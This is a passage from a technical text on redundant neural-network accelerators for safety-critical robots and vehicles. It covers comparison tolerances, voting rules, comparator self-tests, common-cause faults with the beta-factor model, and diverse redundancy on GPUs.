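| 0.012 | 0.0002 | 52% |

Doubling the tolerance from 0.006 to 0.012 makes false alarms about a million times rarer, while the share of missed faults rises by only eight percentage points. The additional missed faults shift the score slightly, so they matter only when it is already close to the decision threshold. Setting the tolerance well above the normal variation therefore makes sense. Real differences between healthy modules' outputs often have more extreme values than a normal distribution would give, so the designer has to measure them in a long run on healthy hardware.

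This reasoning works for final scores but not for intermediate layers, where a small difference can have a large effect later. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) put 1,160 optimised kernels that had passed a standard tolerance test into 13 models. At least one final output changed in 55.28% of 2,739 evaluations. Usually very few outputs changed, with a median of 0.07% of inputs. But in 11 evaluations accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst case a language model's score on a knowledge test fell from 67.0% to 5.5%.

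Wang and colleagues also added artificial errors of a chosen size. In one language model, errors of the same size changed the answers to 73.6% of questions when added after one normalisation step, but changed no answers when added at the output layer. In about half of the configurations, a larger error sometimes changed fewer answers than a smaller one. A single tolerance for all layers is therefore hard to justify.

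These experiments concern software changes that affect every call to a kernel, so they don't give a rate for hardware faults. The kernels also passed their tests on separate inputs, so some may have exceeded the tolerance on real data. Still, a designer who wants to tolerate differences in intermediate layers should set each layer's limit by fault injection, or compare only final outputs.

### Telling a near-tie from a fault

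Tolerances don't remove all harmless disagreements about labels. If the threshold for detecting a person is 0.5, a healthy module with a score of 0.501 will report a person, while another with a score of 0.499 will not. The same happens in language models when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

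The margin between the two best candidates can help a checker tell rounding differences from faults. Chen compared 16,384 token choices from the two 8-bit kernels and found that the choices that changed were concentrated where the margin was small. A randomly picked changed choice had a smaller margin than a randomly picked unchanged one about 94% of the time. If the labels differ but both modules had small margins, rounding is the likely cause. If one module gives the person a score of 0.95 and the other gives 0.02, a fault is far more likely.

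### Matching detection boxes

A detector returns a list of boxes, and two healthy copies may list them in a different order or place them slightly differently. The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The same IoU limit allows much less movement for small boxes than for large ones. Suppose copy A draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and copy B draws the same box 10 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 90×200 pixels and together cover 110×200, so the IoU is 0.82. For a distant person in a 10×20-pixel box, a shift of 5 pixels to the right reduces the IoU to 0.33.

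A checker can match two lists in four steps:

1. Keep all boxes with a score above 0.4, although the robot reacts only to those above 0.5.
2. Calculate the IoU for each pair of boxes with the same label, one from each copy.
3. Match the pair with the highest IoU first, use each box only once, and stop when no remaining pair reaches the minimum IoU.
4. Report a mismatch for every unmatched box with a score above 0.5.

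The lower limit in the first step prevents many false alarms. If A scores a person at 0.51 and B scores the same person at 0.49, B's box is still available for matching. Using each box only once matters when two people stand close together, because otherwise one box from B could match both of A's boxes and hide the fact that B missed a person.

The minimum IoU should be higher than the 0.5 common in accuracy tests, because those tests allow for the detector's own errors. Copies of the same network on the same image should place their boxes within a fraction of a pixel of each other. Even for a 10-pixel box, a half-pixel shift along one axis leaves an IoU of 0.90.

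*Non-maximum suppression*, the step in which a detector keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest, can still cause false alarms. If two candidate boxes have almost the same score, a rounding difference can make the copies keep different ones. Comparing the candidates before this step avoids the problem but gives the checker many more boxes to match.

### When only one copy reports the person

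Under 1oo2, the robot stops because A reports the person, but under 2oo2 it keeps moving because B doesn't. If a fault instead makes B report a person who isn't there, 1oo2 stops the robot needlessly, while 2oo2 lets it continue. A checker that stops the robot whenever A and B disagree about a person acts exactly like 1oo2.

Let *p* be the probability that a copy misses a person who is there, and *q* the probability that it reports one who isn't. If the copies fail independently and *p* and *q* are both 0.01, the results are as follows:

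| Rule | Robot misses the person | Robot stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | *p* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | *p*² = 0.0001 | 2*q* − *q*² = 0.0199 |
| 2oo2 | 2*p* − *p*² = 0.0199 | *q*² = 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.000298 | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.000298 |

With a majority vote among three copies (2oo3), the robot misses a person about three times as often as under 1oo2 but makes about 1/67 as many needless stops. For a robot that can stop at any time, 1oo2 is therefore the safest rule in the table, and it needs less hardware than 2oo3. The third copy is worthwhile if needless stops are expensive or dangerous, as they are for a car on a motorway.

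Software that combines detectors uses similar rules under different names. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three methods: "affirmative" keeps every box, "consensus" keeps boxes found by at least half of the detectors, and "unanimous" keeps only boxes found by all of them. With two detectors, half is one, so "consensus" keeps every box and works like 1oo2. A designer who wants "consensus" to work as a majority vote needs at least three detectors.

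Other programs merge the scores. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) describes a tool that offers voting, averaging and taking the maximum. The last two can give opposite results for the robot. If A's score for the person is 0.9 and B's is 0, a plain average is 0.45, which is below the tool's default threshold of 0.5, so the detection is dropped. The maximum is 0.9, so the robot stops. With any method, the checker should record the disagreement before merging, because the merged result no longer shows it.

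Flad and colleagues describe voters that also use each module's own status report, which can help settle a disagreement between outputs. If B has just reported an uncorrectable memory error, A's result is more credible. The absence of an error report proves little, however, because silent corruption doesn't trigger one.

### What a third copy adds

How the voter should combine three copies depends on the type of output.

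A bit-by-bit voter takes the majority separately for each bit, so it can produce an answer that no copy gave. If faults in two copies lead to the class codes 001, 010 and 100, the bitwise majority is 000. A *word voter* compares whole outputs and reports an error if no two match. By the gate counts that Flad and colleagues give, a 32-bit word voter needs about 290 gates and a bit-by-bit voter 160, a negligible difference next to the size of an accelerator. Bounding boxes also need to be compared whole, because voting on each coordinate separately could produce a box that no copy gave.

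For single numbers that may differ slightly between copies, the voter can take the middle value of the three. One faulty copy then cannot move the result outside the range between the two healthy copies' values.

Let *R* be the probability that a module works correctly throughout a given period. For a pair with *R* = 0.99, the probabilities are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{both right:} \quad & R^2 = 0.9801 \\
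\text{exactly one wrong:} \quad & 2R(1-R) = 0.0198 \\
\text{both wrong:} \quad & (1-R)^2 = 0.0001
\end{aligned}
$$

A duplicated pair is more likely to have a fault than a single module, because it has twice as much hardware that can fail. But the checker can detect the error whenever exactly one copy is wrong. When both are wrong, detection depends on whether the checker compares raw numbers or final labels. Two unrelated faults rarely produce the same wrong number, but they can easily produce the same wrong label, such as "no person".

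Three copies with a majority vote work if at least two of them do:

$$R_{\text{TMR}} = R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3 = 0.999702$$

This assumes a perfect voter. If the voter's reliability is 0.999, the system's reliability falls to 0.999 × 0.999702, or about 0.9987. The probability of failure rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013, most of which comes from the voter. The system is more reliable than a single module only if the voter's reliability is above 0.9903.

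Triplication also loses its advantage over long periods without repair. If modules fail at a constant rate, three copies with a majority vote have a mean time to failure five-sixths that of a single module, because the system fails once two copies have failed. Triplication is still much more reliable early on, while *R* is close to 1, so it suits systems that promptly repair or replace faulty modules.

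All these formulas assume that the copies fail independently. If a single event had a 0.001 probability of corrupting both copies of the pair in the same way, such corruption would be ten times as likely as two independent failures.

### Faults in the checker

Someone will soon notice a comparator stuck at "different" because it raises constant alarms, but one stuck at "equal", the earlier example of a latent fault, can go unnoticed.

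For random faults, the risk is small. If such a comparator fault has a rate of 1 FIT and harmful accelerator faults have the earlier rate of 35 FIT, the probability that the comparator fails first and the accelerator later is about 2 in a billion over 10,000 hours of driving. This assumes that the comparison worked at the start. A manufacturing defect or a software mistake that leaves the comparison switched off would be present from the first hour, but tests can find both.

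Texas Instruments (2020) describes such tests for a processor with two lockstep cores. In the self-test, the comparator receives known patterns instead of the cores' outputs. Both inputs are all ones, except for one flipped bit in one of them. The test repeats this for every signal on both inputs. The comparator should report a mismatch each time and is faulty if it reports a match. Testing one bit at a time is necessary because a comparator that ignored one signal would still pass a test that flipped all of them at once.

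A second test, called error forcing, checks that the comparator's alarm reaches the rest of the system. It feeds the comparator two opposite patterns to raise the real error signal. Texas Instruments notes that the cores run without comparison for that one clock cycle, after which the hardware returns to lockstep mode automatically. After a self-test, software can also confirm that comparison is active again by inverting selected core outputs, which Texas Instruments says should trigger an ordinary comparison error.

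A later microcontroller family has redundant comparators, and Texas Instruments (2024) provides a separate forced error for each. A single test of the combined alarm would pass even if one comparator were broken. A successful test triggers the same urgent interrupt as a real fault, so Texas Instruments adds a flag that lets software tell the two apart.

A software checker for two GPU modules needs equivalent tests. While the robot is standing still, a test program can remove the person from B's result for a stored image and confirm that the checker reports a mismatch. Other tests should delay a result, omit it, repeat an old one or insert an invalid number. If the program suppresses the robot's normal response during a test, the suppression must end automatically after one frame. Otherwise, a crash during the test could leave that response permanently disabled.

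A *self-checking* comparator detects many of its own faults during normal operation. In a common design, it reports its result on two wires that carry opposite values, 01 or 10, when it is working correctly. Both patterns occur regularly, so if one wire is stuck at 1, the next change produces 11, which is invalid and counts as an alarm. Flad and colleagues report that a design with redundant voter copies and an internal check improved reliability by about 26% over a single unprotected voter.

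The copies must ultimately control one robot. Two checkers can each control a separate switch in the motor's power supply, with the switches in series so that either can cut the power and one faulty checker cannot keep the robot moving. The processors that deliver results to the checkers also need protection, as Doran and colleagues point out for GPU modules, because an error on the way to the checker can cause a false alarm or hide a real mismatch.

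### Responding to a mismatch

The first response is to block the suspect result. Flad and colleagues describe an encryption circuit that holds its previous output until its two copies agree again. In the robot, holding the previous output would be dangerous if that output was "no person". The robot may hold an old result only as long as the fault-tolerant time interval allows, and then it has to stop.

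The checker can then find out what kind of fault it is dealing with by trying progressively stronger remedies:

1. **Repeat the computation with the same input.** If the mismatch disappears, the fault was probably transient.
2. **Reload the weights and settings, then repeat.** If this helps, a transient fault had probably left a wrong value in memory. The run of "bird" answers in the proton test ended with such a reload.
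3. **Reset the module and run stored test images.** This clears errors that a reload doesn't reach, such as a corrupted driver state.
4. **Take the module out of service.** If the same input still causes a mismatch, the fault is probably permanent.

Repeating the same input matters because a permanent fault may affect only some inputs. If the checker waited for the next frame instead, the mismatch could disappear because the image had changed. The later steps can take seconds, so the robot usually has to stop or slow down while they run.

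Intermittent faults may disappear at the first step and return later, but a simple counter can catch many of them. Suppose it adds 10 for each mismatch, subtracts 1 for each matching frame without going below zero, and takes the pair out of service at 30. After an isolated transient fault, the count returns to zero in ten matching frames. Three mismatches in a row reach the limit, and a mismatch in every fifth frame reaches it in about 0.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. But a mismatch in every twentieth frame never does, so the checker also needs a count over days or weeks. The location of the errors also helps identify their cause, because particle strikes hit random places, while a defect tends to affect the same layer or output channel repeatedly.

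With three modules, the system can repair one while the other two continue. Flad and colleagues describe one method that holds the repaired module at an agreed checkpoint until the other two reach the same state, and then all three continue in step. If the repair fails, the designer has to choose a new rule for the remaining pair. For the robot, that rule should be 1oo2, so that either module can still stop the robot.

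Restarting modules before they show any error, called rejuvenation, can also help keep a majority of them correct. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) explores this for replicated perception systems under persistent threats. Against hardware faults, restarting one module at a time clears flipped bits from its memory before a second module develops an error. Restarting does not repair permanent faults, and during each restart the system has only two copies to compare.

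## Stopping one event from corrupting both copies alike

Duplication works because two unrelated faults rarely produce the same wrong result. A common-cause fault, a single event that disturbs both copies, can make them wrong in the same way. The error escapes the checker only if the copies still match at the point of comparison. If a voltage drop makes copy A output 4 and copy B output 17 when both should output 20, the checker still reports a mismatch. As with unrelated faults, comparing labels misses more of these errors than comparing raw numbers.

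Steininger and Tummeltshammer (2011), in *Replicated processors on a single die*, used simulation and experiments to study how often two processor cores on one chip fail together. They found that an error escapes detection only if the disturbance affects almost the same place in both cores at almost the same moment. Even small asymmetries between the cores make this far less likely. Most countermeasures therefore make the copies differ in time, place or design.

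### What the copies share

The power supply and the clock are the most obvious shared parts. *SafeLS* (2023), which describes a lockstep version of an open processor core, names both as ways one fault can reach every copy. A dip in supply voltage slows the logic gates in both copies, and an early clock edge makes registers in both store their inputs too soon. Two copies on one chip can also disturb each other through the silicon they share.

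Heat slows both copies, but Steininger and Tummeltshammer considered it unlikely to make their errors coincide closely enough to escape the checker. An overheated pair is more likely to produce two different wrong results, in which case the checker detects the mismatch and the system stops.

Memory and interconnect can deliver the same wrong data to both copies. Error-correcting codes catch most corrupted words, but a fault can also change an address. If both copies use the same data layout and a disturbance flips the same address bit in each, both read the same wrong word. *Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) proposes giving redundant copies of a program different memory layouts, so that the same address error sends them to different locations. It cites experiments in which electromagnetic pulses disturbed instructions in strongly correlated ways. The method is meant for ordinary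 program code, but a designer could store two copies of a network's weights at different offsets for the same reason.

Finally, both copies can have the same manufacturing defect. Suppose a production problem makes one wire in every multiplier slightly too thin, so that certain multiplications give wrong results when the chip is warm. Two identical accelerators would then make the same mistake on the same data, even if they processed it at different times.

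### One voltage drop, with and without an offset

Suppose two copies of an accelerator run at 500 MHz. Each addition has 2 nanoseconds to finish before a register stores the result, and the slowest additions take 1.8 nanoseconds. If a dip in the shared power supply slows every gate by 15% for one clock cycle, the slowest additions need 2.07 nanoseconds and their last bit arrives too late.

At that moment copy A adds 100 to a running sum of 4,000. In binary, this addition sets off a chain of carries that ends at the bit worth 4,096. The register misses that bit and stores 4 instead of 4,100. If copy B runs in the same cycle, it does the same addition and also stores 4. Both final sums are then 4,096 too low, so the checker detects no mismatch.

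Now suppose B runs one cycle behind. When the voltage dips, B is still on the previous addition, 3,968 + 32, which needs no carries. It finishes in time, and B stores 4,000. A cycle later the voltage has recovered, and B correctly computes 4,100. The final sums differ by 4,096, so the checker reports a mismatch.

A one-cycle offset is less convincing if the dip lasts longer. Let the dip last *d* cycles at a constant depth, let the offset be *s* cycles, and let *v* be the probability that a given addition is slow enough to fail. The copies then have *d* − *s* additions in common during the dip, and each performs *s* additions that the other doesn't. The error escapes if at least one of the common additions fails and none of the others does:

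$$P = \left[1-(1-v)^{d-s}\right](1-v)^{2s}$$

For a dip of ten cycles and *v* = 1%:

| Offset | Probability of an escape |
|---|---|
| none | 9.6% |
| 1 cycle | 8.5% |
| 5 cycles | 4.4% |
| 10 cycles | 0 |

Real dips change in depth from one cycle to the next, so a short offset probably helps more than the table suggests. But Safe-NEureka's single-cycle offset is only 2 nanoseconds, and a designer who relies on an offset should measure how long disturbances last on the actual board.

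Kottke and Steininger (2004), in *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment*, ran a pair of automotive processor cores 1.5 cycles apart. The second core runs on the inverted clock, so the two cores never store results on the same clock edge. Interrupt and reset signals travel to the cores as opposite values, and the second core's signal is inverted back only after its delay. A pulse of interference that pushes both wires the same way therefore reaches the two cores as different values. To keep wrong values out of memory, the design holds back every write until the comparison is complete. This makes writes two cycles slower and requires at least two cycles between a write and the next read.

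The best direct evidence that offsets work against supply faults is also old. Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009), in *Power supply induced common cause faults*, injected faults into three dual-core processors, one on an FPGA and two on commercial chips. An unprotected pair proved vulnerable. Running the cores at different times worked particularly well as a countermeasure, and so did combining a voltage monitor with wider timing margins. The margins give slowed gates more time to finish, and the monitor raises an alarm when the voltage falls too far. A large multiplier array draws far more current than these small processor cores, so its supply dips may be quite different.

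### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers usually estimate the effect of common-cause faults with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of a module's fault rate comes from events that strike both copies, while the rest strikes one copy at a time. In the earlier example, one accelerator had a harmful fault rate of 35 FIT. If β is 2%, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{both copies:} \quad & 0.02 \times 35 = 0.7 \text{ FIT} \\
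\text{one copy only:} \quad & 0.98 \times 35 = 34.3 \text{ FIT per copy}
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the model's cautious assumption that the comparison misses all 0.7 FIT of common-cause faults, only 0.3 FIT of the 1 FIT budget is left for other undetected faults. The checker therefore has to catch 99.1% of the harmful faults that strike only the copy in use, compared with 97.1% if there were no common-cause faults.

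| β | Strikes both copies | Detection needed for the other faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.175 FIT | 97.6% |
| 2% | 0.7 FIT | 99.1% |
| 5% | 1.75 FIT | budget already exceeded |
| 10% | 3.5 FIT | budget already exceeded |

Common-cause faults dominate because independent faults so rarely coincide. If the checker catches every fault in a single copy within a 33-millisecond frame, two unrelated harmful faults in the same frame contribute less than a billionth of a FIT. In this simple model, adding a third identical copy doesn't reduce the 0.7 FIT from common-cause faults, since the event affects all three copies.

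The hard part of using the model is estimating β. Annex D of IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2010) gives a method in which the analyst scores the design on points such as separation, diversity and testing, then looks up β in a table. According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, the annex gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as sensors and valves. exida's own calculation tool defaults to 10%. For the example accelerator, the range for programmable electronics runs from well within the budget to nearly twice it.

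Annex E of the standard's second part gives a separate method for two copies on one chip. eeNews Europe's *Functional safety for integrated circuits* describes the annex as apparently written for lockstep microcontrollers. The annex covers identical digital circuits and gives no guidance for on-chip copies that differ in design. Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, notes that the annex limits the on-chip β to 25% for the standard's second-highest safety level, and argues that a higher value can be acceptable if the chip's failure rate is low enough. By the same reasoning, a β within the limit can be too high if the chip's failure rate is high. At 25%, the example accelerator would have 8.75 FIT of common-cause faults, almost nine times its budget.

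Tummeltshammer (2009), in *Analysis of common cause faults in dual core architectures*, questioned whether the very high common-cause failure rates that standards predict for single chips are reasonable for a pair that compares outputs extremely quickly. A pair that does so every cycle has many chances to catch a difference, and most disturbances produce one. The share of faults that escape detection may therefore be far lower than β.

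Field data can't easily settle the value of β. At 0.7 FIT, a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have one such event about every four years. If the event escaped detection, the copies would agree and the log would contain no mismatch. Supply-fault experiments can measure what share of dips escape detection, but someone still has to estimate how often such dips occur in service. A β of 2% is best treated as an assumption to vary. If the design meets its budget at 2% but fails at 3%, it needs better separation between the copies, because no one can justify choosing 2% over 3%.

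### Running the same kernel twice on one GPU

A GPU contains many identical processors, so it can in principle act as both copies. At the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in 2019, Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms*, asked when this gives real protection against common-cause faults. In their scheme, a lockstep microcontroller duplicates the input data, starts the same kernel twice, and compares the two results itself. They set three requirements:

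1. The two runs must not use the same functional unit for the same computation on the same data.
2. If one fault affects several identical units, those units must produce different errors.
3. Parts that exist only once, such as buses, need their own protection, such as error-correcting codes.

The first requirement covers permanent defects and the second covers events such as voltage drops. Whether a GPU meets them depends on the kernel. NVIDIA's GPUs group their arithmetic units into *streaming multiprocessors*, and a scheduler assigns parts of the kernel to them by rules NVIDIA does not publish. Alcaide and colleagues found three kinds of behaviour.

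A short kernel finishes before its second copy starts, so both copies may use the same units. Running short kernels on the lockstep microcontroller instead avoids this problem. A kernel that takes a few microseconds on the GPU should usually take less than a millisecond there, even if it runs 100 times slower.

*Heavy* kernels use more than half of the GPU, so the second copy has to wait for the first and may run on the same units. The programmer can split such a kernel or give each thread more work, so that each copy needs fewer units at a time and both can run side by side.

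Two copies of a *friendly* kernel already fit side by side on the GPU. The programmer starts each copy in its own *stream*, a queue of GPU work. On the GPUs in the study, a multiprocessor runs threads from only one stream at a time, so the two copies use different multiprocessors. The processor also launches the copies one after the other, with a measured offset of 9 to 18 microseconds.

Alcaide and colleagues timed the method with general computing benchmarks on an NVIDIA GTX 1050 Ti, a consumer GPU with six multiprocessors. Friendly kernels took less than twice as long as a single run because the copies overlapped. Heavy kernels took more than twice as long, and splitting made two of them about 2.5 times slower again. Nearest-neighbour search slowed the most, because its duplicated data no longer fit in the GPU's cache and took long to compare. Redundancy multiplied its running time by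 32.5, and splitting raised that to about 80. The one short kernel that also had a CPU version took about seven times as long on the CPU. For most kernels, the comparison took less than 1% of the time.

These benchmarks are a poor guide to how much a particular neural network would slow down. A network runs dozens of kernels in sequence, and its large layers can fill a GPU. Suppose an inference takes 8 milliseconds. Two overlapping copies would take up to 16. If most of the kernels were heavy and splitting them slowed them as much as it did in the study, the total would be about 40 milliseconds, too long for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds.

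The protection also depends on the offset lasting through the run, which Alcaide and colleagues assumed after measuring it only at the start. Copies that compete for memory can drift, and one may catch up with the other. They also injected no faults, so their results show that the copies can run in different places and start at different times, but not how many errors the comparison catches.

The GPU's shared scheduler is another weakness. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that faults in GPU control logic could corrupt several tasks and tended to leave a task's output memory at its initial zeros. If such a fault cancelled both copies of a kernel, both output buffers would contain zeros and the comparison would succeed. In a person detector, all zeros could mean that nobody is there. Filling the two buffers with different patterns before each run is a simple precaution,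 because two cancelled kernels would then leave different contents behind.

### Why the second run has to move

Suppose a multiplier in multiprocessor 3 has a permanent defect that keeps the output bit worth 64 stuck at 1. For 10 × 3, it returns 94 instead of 30. If the GPU repeats the computation on the same multiplier, it gets 94 again, and the two results agree. Waiting longer before repeating it doesn't help, because the defect is still there. If the GPU repeats the computation on multiprocessor 4 instead, it gets 30, and the checker reports a mismatch.

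Adding more repetitions on the same core doesn't reliably catch permanent faults either. Flad and colleagues describe a scheme that runs each task three times, on the same core or on different ones, and takes a majority vote. On a single core, the vote masks a transient fault in one run, but a permanent fault can produce the same wrong answer in all three. Data centres keep finding defective chips, and repeating a task on the same core would let their wrong answers through.

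In a second 2019 study, *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems*, Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues were more cautious about what software can guarantee. If software cannot control the scheduler, the same part of both copies may still run on one multiprocessor, or on two at exactly the same moment. They also noted that newer GPUs may place fewer limits on running different kernels on one multiprocessor, which would undermine the remedy for friendly kernels. They therefore proposed two small changes to the GPU's scheduler.

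The first, called SRRS, runs the copies one after the other on an otherwise idle GPU. Each run assigns the parts of the kernel to the multiprocessors in a fixed rotation, but the second run starts at a different multiprocessor. Suppose there are six parts and six multiprocessors, both numbered 0 to 5. In the first run, each part goes to the multiprocessor with the same number. In the second, each part goes to the next multiprocessor, and part 5 goes to multiprocessor 0. A defect in multiprocessor 3 can then corrupt part 3 in the first run and part 2 in the second. If the checker finds mismatches in parts 2 and 3, it can infer that the defect is in multiprocessor 3, the only one that handled both.

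The second change, called HALF, reserves half of the multiprocessors for each copy and lets both run together. The copies start at slightly different times because the processor launches one after the other.

In nine of eleven benchmarks on a simulated GPU with six multiprocessors, HALF took negligibly longer than running both copies under the ordinary scheduler. In the worst benchmark, it took 10% longer. SRRS took up to 99% longer because it prevents friendly kernels from overlapping. It suits short and heavy kernels, which hardly overlap anyway. Alcaide and colleagues also imitated the timing of SRRS on a real GPU, and all but two of the benchmark programs took hardly longer overall than without redundancy. However, most of those programs spent little of their time in GPU kernels, while the two exceptions spent most of it there. Neural-network inference is probably closer to the exceptions.

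A scheduler fault could also put both copies on the same multiprocessor without changing any result. A later defect in that multiprocessor could then affect both copies in the same way and go undetected. Alcaide and colleagues therefore call for periodic tests of the scheduler, for the same reason that a comparator needs them.

On Intel GPUs, software can enforce the separation without a hardware change. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* (Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that guarantees that redundant threads use physically different execution units. *Increased reliability on Intel GPUs via software diverse redundancy* (Andriotis, 2023) explains how it works. The program starts as many software threads as the GPU has hardware threads. Each thread calls a built-in function to identify the hardware thread it is running on.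 Threads in the first half of the GPU then take work from one copy, and threads in the second half take work from the other. The scheduler can place the threads anywhere, because their work is selected after placement. Andriotis and colleagues describe the overhead as acceptable. The guarantee covers only where the threads run, so the designer still has to make sure that the two halves don't perform the same step at the same moment.

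Later work has moved towards checking GPUs from outside. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* proposes that a small, well-protected part of the chip could launch the redundant kernels and control their placement. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* compares results by meaning, which lets the copies differ more. If the two copies use the same kernels, both approaches still require knowing where the GPU runs each copy.

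An accelerator can also keep working after a self-test finds defective multipliers. Tedeschi and colleagues describe two designs, FSA and HyCA, in which spare units redo the work of those multipliers. Both add only about 3% to the area. Because they depend on the self-test, they are too slow to catch transient faults, so they can complement a comparison but not replace it.

### What each countermeasure stops and costs

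| Measure | Stops | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggering | Brief dips, clock glitches and interference | Permanent defects, long disturbances, wrong shared data | Delay registers and later results |
| Physical separation | Defects and particle strikes in one place | Dips in a shared supply, defects that all units have | Layout constraints, or a second chip |
| Separate supplies | Failure or overload of one supply | Clock faults, disturbances that reach both supplies | More components, wiring and board space |
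| Different hardware | Most of the above, and design mistakes in one type of chip | Wrong shared inputs, mistakes of the network itself | A second design to build and verify, and a looser comparison |

Staggering adds the least overhead of these measures and has the best experimental support, so a tightly coupled pair should nearly always use it. It works well with physical separation, which covers lasting defects in a single place, while staggering covers brief events. ZuSE-KI-Mobil combines the two by repeating each calculation some cycles later on a different processing element.

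Separate power supplies are harder to justify on a single chip. Tummeltshammer and Steininger turned to other countermeasures because adding a second supply can take prohibitive effort. A voltage monitor with wider timing margins is a reasonable substitute on one chip, though the margins reduce speed or increase power use. Separate supplies are much easier to provide for two boards, but both may still depend on the same car battery.

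Timing drift staggers loosely coupled modules somewhat, but a designer can't rely on it. Two modules that start on the same frame and run the same kernels may still be in step when a disturbance comes. Deliberately starting one of them a millisecond late makes this much less likely and uses almost none of a 200-millisecond fault-tolerant time interval.

Software can also enforce or check an offset between ordinary processor cores. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* compares several such designs. SafeDE enforces diversity between two cores that run the same program, but only certain programs can use it. SafeDM can be used more widely. Both address only common-cause faults, so the system still needs to compare the results.

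### Identical or different hardware

Part of the case for identical hardware is its lower cost. Alcaide and colleagues estimate that pairing a GPU with a different kind of accelerator nearly doubles the cost of design and verification, because engineers have to write, test and certify the network's software for both. Identical copies need only one design and are easier to compare bit for bit. Steininger and Tummeltshammer's results also suggest that protecting against physical disturbances doesn't require a completely different chip, since a small asymmetry removes most of the undetected errors.

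Different hardware works better than identical copies against faults that an offset in time or space can't separate. If the rounding circuit has a design mistake, or every chip from a production line has the same weak wire, identical copies fail in the same way whenever they run and wherever they are placed. For the same reason, they are poorly suited to ISO 26262 decomposition. The second device can be smaller than the first. *Envisioning a Safety Island* proposes a cheaper accelerator with lower-precision arithmetic that only has to detect large errors in the main accelerator's output.

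The looser comparison can cancel the benefit of using different hardware. Suppose different hardware reduces β from 2% to 0.2%. Common-cause faults then fall by 0.63 FIT, from 0.7 to 0.07. But the pair misses more faults than before if the tolerance between the two devices lets through more than an extra 1.8% of the harmful faults that strike only the copy in use. This is another reason to compare final outputs, such as the detected objects, when the devices differ.

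If random faults are the only concern, identical accelerators that run with a time offset and sit in separate locations are usually better value. Different hardware is worth the extra cost when the chip is new and its design mistakes are still unknown, or when a mistake shared by a whole fleet would be intolerable.

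## Recognising the errors that both copies share by design

Suppose a robot's person detector mistakes a worker in a rain cape for a traffic cone. Two healthy modules running this network on the same image both report a cone, their results match bit for bit, and the robot keeps moving. The match shows that both modules carried out the same computation, but is no evidence that the answer is right. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) also warns that identical copies of a model could all fail in the same way.

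Such mistakes are far more common than the faults that lockstep is meant to catch. The accelerator in the earlier example had a harmful fault rate of 35 FIT. At 30 frames a second, that is about one harmful fault in 3 trillion inferences, whereas a good detector can easily miss one object in a hundred.

### Which checks detect shared errors

| Shared cause | An identical pair detects it only if | Checks that can detect it |
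|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor frame | the damage occurs after the split | Checksum and frame number from the camera, second sensor |
| Damaged weight file | one module's copy differs from the other's | Checksum recorded at release |
| Compiler or quantisation bug | the modules run differently compiled versions | Comparison with the original network on test images |
| Flaw from training | never | Tests on separate data, different model or sensor |
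| Unfamiliar scene | never | Monitor for unusual inputs, different type of sensor |
| Adversarial input | the modules see different images | Second sensor, map data, sometimes a different model |

The splitter's checksum detects only corruption that occurs after the splitter calculates it. If a camera fault blanks half the frame, the splitter calculates a valid checksum for the damaged frame. The camera should therefore add the checksum and frame number itself, as soon as it reads out the frame. The frame number also reveals when a camera keeps sending the same frame.

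Both checks miss a dirty lens, but a second camera can reveal it. A second camera helps less against the network's own mistakes. In Nagao and Machida's driving simulator, one detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects. When a second camera was added 30 centimetres to the side, the same detector was wrong on 15.5% of objects in both images. When a different detector was run on the original image instead, both detectors were wrong on 9.6% of objects.

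*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) describes a monitor that uses a network's activations to detect corrupted images and memory faults and tell them apart. This is useful because a dirty lens and faulty memory need different repairs.

*Quantisation* converts a trained network's floating-point numbers to a smaller format, such as 8-bit integers. If a bug in the conversion halves one layer's scale factor, both modules compute the same wrong values. Engineers can find such bugs by running the original and converted networks on the same test images and comparing them layer by layer. The conversion always causes small differences, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The test images should include rare objects and extreme lighting, because a bug may affect only unusually large activations. Engineers have to repeat the test after every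 compiler update.

*Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) discusses two warning signs for unfamiliar scenes: disagreement between models, and contradictions between sensors, such as a radar detection with no match in the camera image. It also cautions that many studies of model disagreement use toy problems and test only classification, which is much simpler than driving.

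An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the network misread it, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes combining several networks, partly to counter such attacks. But an attack designed for one network often works on others trained for the same task, so a second network is not a dependable defence. A map that lists the speed limit is a more independent check.

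### Protecting the stored weights

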